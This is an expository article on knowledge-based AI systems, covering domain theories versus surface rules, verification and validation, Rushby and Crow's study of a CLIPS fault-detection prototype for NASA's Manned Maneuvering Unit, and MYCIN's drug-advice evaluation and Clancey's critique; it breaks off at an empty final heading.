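# Deriving an AI system's rules from the theory of its domain, and whether this makes the system verifiable

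## Rules, domain theories and what it means to verify them

A knowledge-based system is a computer program that stores statements about a subject separately from the general procedure it uses to draw conclusions from them. Since the 1970s engineers have built such systems to advise doctors on drugs, find faults in spacecraft and answer chemistry questions. The statements can be rules of thumb that experts report in interviews. Builders can also derive specific rules from a general account of how the subject works, such as the physics of a machine or the physiology of an organ. Some researchers hold that engineers can verify a system only if its rules follow from such an account. How strong that claim is depends on what "verify" means, and authors use the word in several ways.

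### Knowledge bases, inference engines and production rules

The store of statements is the knowledge base, and the general procedure is the inference engine. Morell (1989), in *Use of Metaknowledge in the Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems*, compared them to a system of formal logic, with the knowledge base as the axioms and the engine as the rules of inference that permit each step toward a conclusion. In Morell's example of a computer's help system, the knowledge base is a folder of help files, one for each command, and the engine is the program that finds and displays the right file. Someone can add a file for a new command without changing the program.

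The computer scientist John Rushby used a temperature converter to show how this differs from ordinary programming. In the version that Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, gave, the knowledge base holds a single statement:

C = (F − 32) × 5/9

The equation relates a Fahrenheit temperature to a Celsius one and contains no instructions for converting one to the other. An engine that can solve for whichever temperature is missing can use it to convert in either direction. In an ordinary program, the programmer has to work out both conversions beforehand and write a branch for each: if the user wants Celsius, compute (F − 32) × 5/9, and otherwise compute C × 9/5 + 32.

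An online programming textbook from Source Academy explains how to build such an engine. The equation, written as 9C = 5(F − 32), becomes a network of constraints: two multiplications, an addition and the constants 9, 5 and 32. Each constraint fills in a missing value as soon as it has enough of the others. If the user enters C = 25, the first multiplication gives 9 × 25 = 225. The second multiplication must also equal 225, so its missing factor is 225 ÷ 5 = 45, and the addition gives 45 + 32 = 77 °F. If the user then enters F = 212 without clearing the 25, the program reports a contradiction, because the two values don't satisfy the equation together. Once the user clears the 25, the same network calculates 100 °C from 212 °F.

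This generality often makes reasoning computationally hard, as Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*. They note that a special-purpose algorithm finds a shortest path more efficiently than an engine working from the definition of one. Engineers therefore often turn general statements into rules or tables that run faster, a step called compilation. The converter with two branches is in effect a compiled form of the equation, because somebody solved it for C and for F ahead of time.

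Many knowledge bases hold production rules instead of equations. A production rule is an if-then statement that the engine applies when its conditions hold. Suppose a car has an outside thermometer and a dashboard lamp that warns of ice. Its knowledge base might contain the rules "if the thermometer reads 32 °F or less, then water on the road can freeze" and "if water on the road can freeze, then light the lamp". At a reading of 30 °F, the engine applies the first rule, whose conclusion satisfies the condition of the second, so it applies that rule too and lights the lamp. In a large rule base, however, several rules may apply at once, and the engine needs a policy for choosing among them. Rushby warned that very similar inputs can then produce very different outputs.

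### Surface rules and domain theories

A driver could have arrived at the 32 °F rule by noticing, over many winters, that puddles freeze when the thermometer reads that low. It would then be a surface rule, which links an observation to a conclusion without stating why the link holds.

An engineer could also have derived it from three more general statements:

- C = (F − 32) × 5/9.
- Water on the road can freeze exactly when the road is at 0 °C or below.
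- The road is as warm as the air around the thermometer.

If the thermometer reads 32 °F or less, then by the equation the air is at 0 °C or less. The road is then just as cold, so water on it can freeze. These statements form a very small domain theory, meaning an explicit general account of how a domain works from which particular rules follow. The finished rule is identical to the driver's, so the if-then format doesn't show where a rule came from. But if the carmaker switches to a Celsius thermometer, the engineer can derive the new threshold at once, while the driver's rule still refers to a Fahrenheit reading that the car no longer shows.

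Older writers call a domain theory "deep knowledge" or a "deep model". Rushby describes it as including the principles, axioms and laws of a particular world, and as supporting conclusions that rules of thumb could not reach. Early expert systems, which are programs for work that normally needs a specialist, mostly used surface rules. Chandrasekaran and Mittal (1999), in *Deep versus compiled knowledge approaches to diagnostic problem-solving*, first published in the early 1980s, described most systems of that time as collections of "pattern → action" rules. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, found that canned tactics were more common than first principles and that the limits of the systems' knowledge often went unstated. According to *A Review of Recent Developments Relating to Deep Knowledge Expert Systems* (1986), one motive for building deeper models was the belief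 that experts' rules of thumb themselves rest on a deeper understanding of the domain.

Whichever kind of knowledge the builders want, they must get it from experts or texts (elicitation) and then write it in a formal language (encoding). Mistakes can enter at both steps.

### Degrees of "first principles"

People use the phrase "first principles" for theories of different depth. Physical laws are the clearest case. The Source Academy textbook gives the relation dAE = FL for a metal rod under load, where d is how far the rod deflects, F the force, L the length, A the cross-sectional area and E the stiffness of the metal. Any four of these quantities determine the fifth, and the relation also applies to many rods that no one has made yet.

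A machine's design description is narrower, covering only one kind of machine. It lists the machine's parts, the connections between them and how each part behaves when it works. Rushby thought machines were good candidates for deep models because someone designed the machine and presumably knows how and why it works. A program can use the description to find which parts, if broken, would explain an unexpected reading, and researchers have formally defined "diagnosis" along these lines.

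Because nobody designed the heart, physiologists have had to infer its organisation from observation. Much of what they can write down is qualitative, such as that one impulse triggers another or that a damaged pathway delays a contraction. Rushby cited medical diagnosis as a field where even experts' knowledge was relatively superficial, and saw little prospect of going beyond surface rules there.

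In other systems the theory is a written text. A chemistry textbook reports laws of nature but leaves a good deal for students to fill in. A company's refund policy holds only because the company adopted it, and whoever encodes it has to worry about ambiguous wording and later amendments, where a physicist would worry about measurement. A program can still derive particular rules from the policy, such as "this customer gets a refund", so the policy can serve as a domain theory, though it is a stretch to call it first principles.

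### Three questions

Let T be the domain theory, r a rule, and B a description of how the system behaves. Let S be the specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The sign ⊨ means "entails", so T ⊨ r holds when r is true in every possible situation in which all of T is true. Three questions apply to any system whose builders claim to have worked from a theory.

1. Do the rules follow from the theory? In symbols, T ⊨ r for every rule r.
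2. Does the theory, together with the system's behaviour, guarantee the specification? In symbols, T ∧ B ⊨ S.
3. Is the theory true of the world? In symbols, W ⊨ T, where W is the actual world and the sign now means "makes true".

For the ice lamp, the derivation from the three general statements already answers the first question. To answer the second, let the specification S be "the lamp is on whenever water on the road can freeze" and the behaviour B be "the lamp is on whenever the thermometer reads 32 °F or less". Suppose water on the road can freeze. Then the road is at 0 °C or below, the air is too, the thermometer reads 32 °F or less, and, by B, the lamp is on. So the theory and B together guarantee S.

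A system can pass on the first question and fail on the second. Suppose the only rule about freezing were "if the thermometer reads 20 °F or less, then water on the road can freeze". That rule follows from the theory, but at 25 °F the lamp stays dark even though water on the road can freeze. Every rule in the knowledge base is right, yet the system breaks its specification because a rule is missing.

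These proofs depend heavily on the statement that the road is as warm as the air. The driver cares about the road, but the thermometer measures only the air, so some assumption has to connect the two. Software engineers have terms for this from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarises. Domain knowledge describes the environment as it is with or without the machine, and a requirement describes it as the customer would like it to be because of the machine. Zave and Jackson would call S a requirement, and they keep "specification" for a statement that a programmer can implement directly, which is closer to B.

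The connecting assumption is also the source of the problem with the third question. On a clear night a road loses heat to the sky and can ice over while the air at the thermometer is still above freezing. When this happens, the theory is false and the lamp stays off despite the ice, even though neither proof contains a mistake.

### What admits proof

Proof is the right kind of answer to the first two questions because both compare written statements with other written statements, though finding a proof may be impractical. A computer can often do the checking if its method of inference is sound, meaning that it derives only true conclusions from true premises. A complete method can derive everything that follows from the premises. Delgrande and colleagues note that practical inference engines may give up soundness or completeness for speed. Rushby's example is Prolog, a logic programming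 language whose interpreters omit a check for efficiency and so can reach conclusions that do not follow. Some reasoning problems are also undecidable, meaning that no procedure settles every case.

No such proof is available for the third question. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, used the incident to explain what a proof about a program can establish. Nobody had proved the Thule system correct, but in Smith's view a proof would probably not have exposed the problem. The designers would have based both the program and its specification on the same model of the sky, and the two could have agreed perfectly even if that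 model had no moon. Smith wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". The notation W ⊨ T imitates model theory, but as Smith pointed out, model theory relates descriptions to models and does not cover how well the models match the world.

Morell found the same gap inside a knowledge base. Suppose a database of football players has two entries, that Joe is male and that Joe is pregnant. The first is wrong if "Joe" stands for a woman named Josephine Doolittle, and the second is wrong if it stands for the quarterback Joe Montana. A program that checks only the symbols cannot identify the wrong entry, because that depends on who Joe is.

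Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, gave the general reason. People can prove a proposition only in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where the meanings of the symbols are fixed and nothing outside can interfere. Their example is the sentence "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." Suppose it rains, but the speaker is out because of a death in the family. The sentence was an honest statement of intent, but it did not allow for such an event. If a visitor instead finds the speaker at home and writing, the visitor still cannot conclude that it is raining. Similarly, a successful prediction does not prove the theory behind it, since another theory might have predicted the same thing, or two errors might have cancelled out.

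Groundwater models have this problem even where the physics is familiar, because they need values for the porosity and conductivity of rock, which nobody has measured everywhere. On this account, observations can still confirm a theory by degrees, and the theory is more likely to be sound the more numerous and varied its successes are. Oreskes and colleagues wrote about hydrology and geochemistry, but they had no doubt that the point also applied to many models in artificial intelligence.

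### Verification and validation

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, given stated assumptions that include the domain theory. It covers the first two questions. Validation means showing that the theory and the specification fit the real world and the users' needs. It covers the third question and whether S was the right thing to require.

That last part is easy to get wrong, as Smith showed with a program for factoring numbers. The specification requires the program, given C, to produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets it, enters 14 hoping for 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. If the programmer rewrites the specification to exclude 1, the answers −1 and −14 still satisfy it. The proofs are correct in both cases, but the specification doesn't capture what its author wanted.

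Writers distinguish verification from validation in different ways. For Rushby, verification means comparing each level of specification, and finally the code, with the level above it. Validation means showing directly that the delivered code satisfies the users' original requirements, which in practice means running tests. Pronskikh (2019), in *Computer Modeling and Simulation*, associates verification with how correctly the code represents a model, and validation with the model's relation to the real world and its intended use. Morell counts a false statement about the domain as a failure of verification, though by the definitions above it is a failure of validation. Oreskes and colleagues reject both words for models of nature because they suggest a yes-or-no verdict, while the evidence comes in degrees. This objection is fair when validation is treated as a certificate of truth, but has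 less force when validation means collecting evidence and stating its limits.

Unlike all of these systems, a learned neural network has no stated theory. Engineers could train one on pairs of Fahrenheit and Celsius readings, adjusting a large set of internal numbers until the outputs matched the examples. The network might then convert temperatures very accurately, but nobody wrote the equation into it, and its internal numbers are not labelled as statements about temperature. The first question therefore has no T to start from. Engineers can still test the network and sometimes prove things about its outputs, but they have to supply the theory and the specification themselves.

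## Rushby's argument for explicit domain models, and the rule base of an astronaut's backpack

In the late 1980s NASA was interested in programs that would help airline pilots diagnose faults in flight. It asked Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, how engineers could assure the quality of such software. Much of the answer concerned testing, but Rushby argued in the conclusions that, for critical applications at least, engineers should give up any rule set that is not based on a causal model.

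### Rules as assembly language

Rushby started from how people built expert systems at the time. A knowledge engineer chose a notation for rules and a matching inference engine, interviewed an expert, wrote the answers down as rules and tried them on small examples. The engineer then kept adding and changing rules until the system seemed to work. Rushby distrusted the whole process. Psychologists had found that people often can't report accurately how they reach their decisions, and the notation tends to influence what the engineer asks for. Once the system seems to work, nobody has a good way to argue that its rules are correct and complete, or that they are better than some other set.

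Rushby blamed the notation of production rules, which lets a system use knowledge efficiently but makes that knowledge hard to examine. In this it resembles assembly language, the low-level code in which early programmers wrote instructions for a particular machine. Programmers later moved to high-level languages, reasoned about correctness in those, and only then translated their programs into efficient code. Rushby wanted knowledge engineers to do the same.

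Rushby argued that any set of rules about a machine reflects some picture of how the machine works, even if nobody has written that picture down. The quality of the picture determines how competent the system is and whether anyone should believe its output, and the rules are only one way of encoding the picture. He therefore wanted engineers to make the picture explicit as a domain theory (his word is "model"), examine it, and only then compile it into rules. He suggested writing the theory in higher-order logic or set theory, and accepted that a program could hardly reason quickly from a theory in that form.

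Even with an accurate mathematical model of an electrical circuit, engineers would still want rules for diagnosing its faults. A program can use the model to diagnose a fault by trying every combination of broken components and calculating the symptoms of each until one matches. A circuit with 20 components that each either work or don't has 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and every further component doubles the number. Rules can get from symptoms to a likely fault much faster. The model is also useful for testing the rules, because a tester can break a component in the model, give the resulting symptoms to the rules, and check whether they lead back to that component.

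Rushby also thought that users were unlikely to trust a system without a causal explanation of its behaviour, even if its demonstrations were impressive. A program can always list the surface rules it applied, but a pilot can't learn from that list why low pressure points to the pump. Rushby listed William Swartout's work among the early signs of a better approach. Swartout's drug-advice program, XPLAIN, derived its rules from a model.

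Rushby argued that a program needs an explicit model of its field, even though human experts often do very well without one. His reasons for the difference were that people also bring common sense and self-awareness to a problem, and that we allow them a degree of fallibility that we don't accept from machines used for serious tasks. The first reason seems stronger. A doctor who arrives at an absurd dose will usually stop and think again, but a rule base has no such safeguard unless someone builds it in. The second reason describes an attitude, which might change if a program made fewer mistakes than the people it replaced.

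Some fields are so poorly understood that experts' "war stories" are the only source of rules. Rushby accepted that systems for such fields might be interesting research but were not ready for serious use. Rules weren't necessarily the best fallback in these fields, either. In one study of hailstorm forecasts, an expert system's predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with actual severity over 453 cases. A simple weighted sum of a few measurements reached 0.36, at a tiny fraction of the cost. The sum contains no theory of hail, so matching an expert system's predictions doesn't require one. But the sum provides no explanation and can't identify an exceptional case.

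### How badly a system may perform

Engineers need a specification to verify a system, and most expert systems had none. Rushby proposed dividing the requirements into two kinds. Service requirements cover matters such as input formats and processing speed, which engineers can specify as precisely as for any other program. Competency requirements cover the system's knowledge or skill. A desired competency requirement describes how well the system should perform, usually by comparison with human experts, and may have to stay vague. A minimum competency requirement limits how badly the system may perform, and Rushby had some hope that this limit could be specified precisely.

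The main example was the Automated Air Load Planning System (AALPS), an SRI program that planned how to load tanks, helicopters and other army equipment onto transport aircraft. It is hard to define the best loading plan and harder to check that a given plan is the best. But the aircraft has to stay stable, even while the crew moves heavy equipment around inside and drops it by parachute. The minimum competency requirement is therefore that the aircraft's trim stays within certain limits at every stage of unloading.

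A second program can check a plan by computing the centre of gravity at each stage:

x = (m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …)

Each m is the mass of the aircraft or of an item still on board, and each x is its position along the aircraft. Suppose an aircraft weighs 40 tonnes and balances at x = 0 when empty, and is carrying two 10-tonne vehicles, one 4 metres forward of that point and one 4 metres behind it. It also balances at 0 when fully loaded, but once the rear vehicle has gone, the centre of gravity is (10 × 4) / 50 = 0.8 metres forward. If the limit is 0.5 metres, the plan fails.

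The check depends on a little physics, but the rules that produced the plan could all be rules of thumb. If the check runs on every plan and blocks the bad ones, engineers can guarantee the requirement without deriving any of those rules from a theory. Verification therefore doesn't always have to begin with the rules. This approach works because bad loading plans are easy to recognise, unlike many wrong diagnoses.

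Rushby also wanted a proof that the system could never produce a bad plan, which is stronger than checking plans one at a time. Rushby illustrated such a proof with a toy program by Patrick Winston that bags groceries. In the example, a bag is full when it holds 6 large items, 12 medium ones or 24 small ones, and may break at 30 pounds. The heaviest large item weighs 4 pounds, and the heaviest medium and small items weigh 2 pounds each. With six products and up to 100 items in an order, there are about 7.8 × 10⁷⁷ cases, far too many to test. Rushby instead noted that an empty bag is safe and then checked whether each rule keeps a safe bag safe.

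- Large items go only into a bag that is empty or holds large items and isn't full. Such a bag has at most 5 items in it, weighing 20 pounds, and one more makes 24.
- Medium items go only into a bag that is empty or holds medium items and isn't full. That means at most 11 items, weighing 22 pounds, and one more makes 24.
- Small items go into any bag that isn't full. A bag of 14 small items can weigh 28 pounds, and the next one brings it to 30.

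Following the third rule can break a bag, so the program needs another condition or the shop needs stronger bags. The rules mention only sizes, and nobody could have found the problem without also knowing the weights.

### What a checker can find in the rules alone

A program can find many problems in a rule base even without a domain theory to compare it with. Preece defines four kinds of anomaly in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*. The ice-warning lamp can illustrate all four.

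| Anomaly | First rule | Second rule | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | If it is 32 °F or less, light the lamp. | If it is 20 °F or less, light the lamp. | The second rule never adds anything. |
| Conflict | If it is 32 °F or less, light the lamp. | If the road is salted, keep the lamp dark. | A cold, salted road calls for both. |
| Circularity | If the road is icy, it is slippery. | If the road is slippery, it is icy. | The engine may go round in a loop. |
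| Missing rule | If the thermometer works and reads 32 °F or less, light the lamp. | If the thermometer works and reads more than 32 °F, keep the lamp dark. | Neither rule covers a broken thermometer. |

Early checkers compared rules mostly in pairs, which isn't enough. Rushby gave an example that includes these four rules:

- If P or Q, then A.
- If Q or R, then B.
- If A, then D.
- If B, then not D.

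No pair of them shows any of the usual anomalies. But if Q is true, the engine concludes both A and B, and from these both D and not D. To catch this, a checker has to trace each conclusion back to the inputs. D follows from P or Q, and "not D" follows from Q or R, so the checker must test whether (P ∨ Q) ∧ (Q ∨ R) can be true, which it is, for instance, whenever Q is true.

Tracing everything back takes a lot of computing. Each input can be true, false or left out of a combination, so n inputs give 3ⁿ combinations in the worst case. According to Preece, a checker from AT&T Bell Laboratories took 10 hours of computing to check 570 rules, though real rule bases seldom came near the worst case. Boeing ran a later version on seven of its own systems and found a variety of faults. Preece's checker, COVER, found faults in systems from Bell Canada, NASA and 3M, and its simplest checks found the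 largest share.

Preece and Shinghal's *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* calls anomalies symptoms of probable errors, but some redundant rules do no harm. More worryingly, a rule base can have no anomalies and still be wrong. Suppose someone at the carmaker types 23 instead of 32, so that the lamp lights at 23 °F or less and stays dark above that. The two rules don't overlap, clash or form a loop, and together they cover every reading, yet the lamp is dark on an icy road at 28 °F.

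Preece regards this as a fundamental limit, since checkers can only inspect the syntax of the rules and have no information about the real world. Even finding some conflicts requires outside information. A checker can detect that "male" and "not male" are incompatible, but someone has to specify that "male" and "pregnant" are.

Supporters of these tools pointed to the number of problems they found. Rushby saw this as a bad sign for rule bases, because if such crude checks found so many problems, deeper ones probably remained. The evidence came from Pearce's comparison of two systems for diagnosing faults in a satellite's electrical power supply. The first had 110 hand-written rules. A checker found seven problems in them, and the system correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated failures. The second had 75 rules, which a program had generated from a qualitative model of the power supply. The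 checker found no problems in these, the system correctly diagnosed all 14 failures, and it took half as long to develop. Engineers could also examine the model instead of the rules, as they would examine source code instead of the compiled program.

This is the most direct support for Rushby's proposal in the 1988 report, and it is encouraging. But it covers only one satellite and 14 simulated failures. If the same people built both systems, some of the improvement may also have come from practice.

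### The backpack and its 104 rules

Two years later Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, tried out some of these ideas on a prototype for NASA's Manned Maneuvering Unit, a backpack that let an astronaut fly outside the space shuttle. The unit had 24 gas thrusters divided between two sides, A and B, each with its own control electronics. When the astronaut moved a hand controller, the electronics worked out which thrusters to fire. If something failed, the astronaut had to find the faulty side by hand, which restricted how NASA could use the unit. Engineers at McDonnell Douglas had written the prototype to see whether AI could take over this job, using CLIPS, a production-rule language from NASA's Johnson Space Center. They meant it only as a demonstration, hadn't tested it exhaustively, and willingly handed over the code.

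The program compares the thruster settings ordered by a side's electronics with those the astronaut's command calls for. If they differ, it treats that side as suspect and tests each side alone in a backup mode. If only one side passes, the program selects it. If both pass, it selects the side that didn't fail the first comparison. If neither passes, the astronaut calls for help.

Of the 104 rules, 73 encode the correct thruster settings. One of them covers a command to pitch in the positive direction, for which side A should fire thrusters B1 and F3. If either is off, or any other thruster on that side is on, the rule records a failure and marks side A as suspect. The other 72 repeat this pattern for other commands and modes, so the 73 rules amount to a table with one rule per row. Another 14 rules handle recovery, 7 test the tanks and thrusters, and 10 print messages or run the demonstration.

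Nobody had written down the model of the backpack that these rules imply. Rushby and Crow pieced it together from the code, the project's documentation and NASA's data book for the real unit. For the recovery procedure they had to take what the program did as what its authors had intended, which is a weak basis for a specification. The model assumes that only one component is faulty at any time and that the astronaut gives only one command at a time. It also differs from the real unit in several ways:

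- The real unit has gyroscopes inside the electronics on each side, and the model has a single separate gyroscope unit.
- The model treats the hand controllers, the gyroscopes and the automatic attitude hold, which stops the astronaut from turning, as simple inputs. The program therefore can't diagnose faults inside them.
- The model leaves out the valves that isolate each side's gas supply.
- In the model the two sides share information about their condition, which they apparently don't in the real unit.

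The most dangerous difference concerns the backup mode. The prototype was built on the assumption that a side's normal and backup modes fail independently, so when side A fails, the program starts by testing A's backup mode. But according to the data book, the unit is guaranteed to survive only one failure, and after a second the shuttle has to come to the rescue. If the modes were independent, the unit should be able to survive two. Rushby and Crow inferred that a side that has failed in normal mode is almost certainly faulty in backup mode too. If so, the program would let electronics that are probably broken fire the thrusters on an astronaut's back. They thought it safer to try the other side first, and the suspect side only if that failed.

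A proof that the rules follow from the model wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the rules match the model, which is probably false. Rushby and Crow noticed it by comparing the assumption with the data book. Rushby had this kind of scrutiny in mind, though here it came after the program was finished.

### The errors

The program also had many errors that didn't depend on the real backpack. It went into an endless loop when the astronaut gave no command. When the astronaut gave two commands at once, none of the testing rules applied, and since the program counts a side as working unless some rule records a failure, it passed both sides without testing them. Rushby and Crow gave it a two-command case in which side A was firing only one of the two thrusters it should have, and it reported no fault. They divided the possible inputs into eleven classes, and the program failed or misbehaved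 on four of them. On two of those four, it reported a "coupled" failure before it had finished testing.

Many of the other errors were slips that people make when they write dozens of nearly identical rules by hand. Four gyroscope rules required the attitude hold to be off where all the others required it to be on. Two rules had the same name. One rule recorded that the program was checking the "thruster" instead of "thrusters", and omitted the check that no other component had already failed. The program recorded four facts that no rule ever used. A cross-referencing tool for CLIPS helped find some of these slips. *Testing validation tools on CLIPS-based expert systems* describes the use of Lockheed's checking tools on the same program.

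The worst error was invisible in the rules themselves. Rushby and Crow had hoped to prove that the program follows its recovery procedure. CLIPS works in cycles, in which it finds every rule whose conditions hold, picks one, applies it and starts again. The way it picks is complicated, so they looked for properties that hold whichever rule it picks. The method is the same as for the grocery bags. Let M be the set of facts in the program's memory, and let I(M) mean that these facts have the desired property. The property must hold for the facts at the start, and

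I(M) ⇒ I(M′)

must hold for every M′ that a single applicable rule can produce from M. If both conditions are met, the property holds for as long as the program runs.

The attempt failed because the program works only if CLIPS picks its rules in a certain order. Suppose side A has failed and the program has switched side B off to test A in backup mode. If A's backup mode is also faulty, the facts in memory satisfy the conditions of two rules at once. One compares A's thruster settings with the table and records a failure, and the other declares A good because no failure is on record. The program finds the fault only if the comparison comes first; otherwise it accepts a broken side without testing it.

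In the original file the comparison rules came before the recovery rules, and the version of CLIPS in use happened to give priority to earlier rules in this situation. The CLIPS manual warns users not to rely on that. When Rushby and Crow put the recovery rules first, without changing the text of any rule, the program treated side A as suspect, never tested it and reported it as sound.

Rushby and Crow called it a dangerous delusion to think that readers could understand a set of rules without knowing how the engine would run them, as enthusiasts for rule-based languages often claimed. Their result is also a problem for anomaly checkers. As Preece notes, these tools treat rules as logical statements, while in many working systems the rules are really steps in a procedure.

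### An ordinary program

Rushby and Crow concluded that the prototype wasn't AI software in any meaningful sense. It looks up expected settings in what amounts to a table and follows a fixed sequence of steps, without the search among possible solutions that they considered typical of AI. They rewrote most of it in about 100 lines of BASIC, a simple general-purpose programming language, while the corresponding 97 rules took up 1,467 lines. The new version also rejects multiple commands instead of passing them as healthy, though they hadn't tested every path through it.

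All this is good evidence that rules with no explicit model behind them cause trouble, but it doesn't test Rushby's remedy. Nobody wrote a domain theory of the backpack, derived new rules from it and compared them with the originals. The BASIC version is clearer because of ordinary programming, and it contains no more physics than the rules did. Rushby and Crow also admitted that the task was unusually ill-suited to a rule language, so some of the trouble came from choosing CLIPS. They believed that serious fault diagnosis would need model-based methods, which reason from a description of how a device works, but they couldn't show this with the backpack study.

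### Requirements in practice

Many projects at the time lacked a clear specification. In *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, French, Culbert and Hamilton report on a survey by IBM and NASA staff of projects at NASA, other government agencies and private companies. Fewer than half of the projects had documented requirements. Without requirements there is no S, so nobody can prove that the system guarantees it. More than 60 per cent of the projects had trouble determining test coverage, which is how much of the system their tests had exercised. Interviews showed that many developers were experts in their own field who had little programming experience and didn't know the existing techniques for measuring coverage. Finished systems were generally less accurate or reliable than people had expected, though it was unclear from the survey whether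 the systems were poor or the expectations too high.

IBM and NASA responded with a four-day course for developers, and then worked directly with two NASA projects. The techniques they taught included minimum competency requirements. One project was a program that helped flight controllers spot electrical faults on the shuttle. The controllers there were usually expert, developer and user at once, and regarded requirements as "more of an enemy than a friend". With help they drafted a requirements document, but then didn't follow the approach as closely as their advisers had hoped. The other project was to assess prototypes for the space station, first for usefulness and then for correctness against minimum requirements. The station's design changed, and no prototype reached the second stage.

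## Drug advice: MYCIN's expert rules and XPLAIN's derived ones

Rushby doubted that medical programs could get beyond surface rules, though he thought well of Swartout's XPLAIN. MYCIN, the best-known medical expert system of the time, had no domain theory. Researchers at Stanford University built it in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, using rules obtained from physicians. In a careful test, it prescribed about as well as specialists did.

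### MYCIN's rules

One MYCIN rule identifies a bacterium from two laboratory findings. If the organism is Gram-negative (it doesn't hold a certain dye) and its cells are round, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*, a group that includes a common cause of meningitis. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the expert believes the conclusion when the conditions hold.

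MYCIN works backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It collects the rules that could settle the goal, turns their conditions into further goals, and asks the doctor for the facts it needs. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, explains that if the doctor types WHY instead of answering, MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply. If the doctor types WHY again, it prints the rule that needs the first rule's conclusion. The doctor can keep asking until MYCIN reaches the main goal, but each answer is another rule.

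### The blinded evaluation

Doctors often have to treat meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, before the laboratory has identified the cause. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in 1979, Yu, Fagan and colleagues compared MYCIN's prescriptions at this stage with those made by people. A physician who didn't know how the program worked chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford, a research fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

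Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on meningitis, then rated the 100 prescriptions. An earlier evaluation, on blood infections, had been hard to interpret, partly because it wasn't blinded. This time the evaluators saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and nobody told them that one prescriber was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the evaluator considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

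| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases accepted by most evaluators | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 42.5% | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
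| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only 2 ratings out of 80. With ten cases, this suggests that it was about as good as the specialists but doesn't show that it was better. The treating doctors did equally well on the last two measures, though they prescribed more heavily. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those a single drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN did not get approval from a majority of the evaluators in three cases. It had prescribed penicillin alone in each, while at least half of the evaluators wanted two drugs.

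Even the best prescriber satisfied the evaluators only 65 per cent of the time, because they often disagreed. If eight authorities can't agree on what a good prescription is, nobody can write a complete specification for a program that prescribes. The requirement "cover the organism causing the infection" is more precise, and resembles one of Rushby's minimum competency requirements, but in these cases nobody knew the organism until after the drugs had to be chosen.

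Yu and colleagues put MYCIN's success down partly to a very detailed knowledge base, drawn from specialists' experience, published cases and hundreds of records from three hospitals. The program also never failed to consider a rare disease. In one case, the patient had had symptoms such as headache for a week before admission, a subtle sign of tuberculosis. So surface rules can perform very well, at least on written summaries, though Yu and colleagues thought MYCIN still needed testing in a clinic.

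### The missing reasons

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and was soon puzzled by one of its simplest rules: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." He understood every word but couldn't see why the rule was correct. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, explains that tetracycline, an antibiotic, binds to growing bone and permanently discolours a child's teeth. MYCIN's rule contains the age and the prohibition but none of the steps that connect them.

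MYCIN can apply the rule without the reason, but a doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule. If the infection might kill the child, treating it matters more than avoiding stained teeth. Knowing the reason also helps people check the rule. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, gives the age limit as 7 instead of 8. The rule alone doesn't show which is right, but someone who knows about the staining can look up when the permanent teeth finish forming.

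Unusual cases also call for knowledge of causes. Doctors in the San Francisco Bay Area once saw patients with meningitis caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus that people normally caught by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. These patients hadn't been there, but freak winds had carried the fungus to them. As Clancey points out, a person can make sense of such cases from the usual account of how the infection spreads, while MYCIN has only its rules.

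Clancey found these gaps while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. To fill some of them, Clancey wrote a program that related 40 of the meningitis rules to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. In one rule, alcoholism is evidence for a certain bacterium. The program's explanation is that alcoholics have low resistance to infection and can inhale organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs.

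Clancey didn't conclude that doctors should diagnose by reasoning from causes. They often can't confirm the intermediate steps, and they often infer how an organism entered the body only after deciding which organism it is. They use the causal account mainly to check that a diagnosis makes sense, or when they are stuck. Causal explanations also have no obvious stopping point, since a full account of the tetracycline rule soon involves chemical bonding.

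A rule can be reliable even when the reason given for it is false. Medical students long used the explanation that "bacteria eat glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists later discredited that explanation, but the rule survived. It follows from a false theory but is still reliable, presumably because clinical experience supports it independently.

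### Getting rules out of experts

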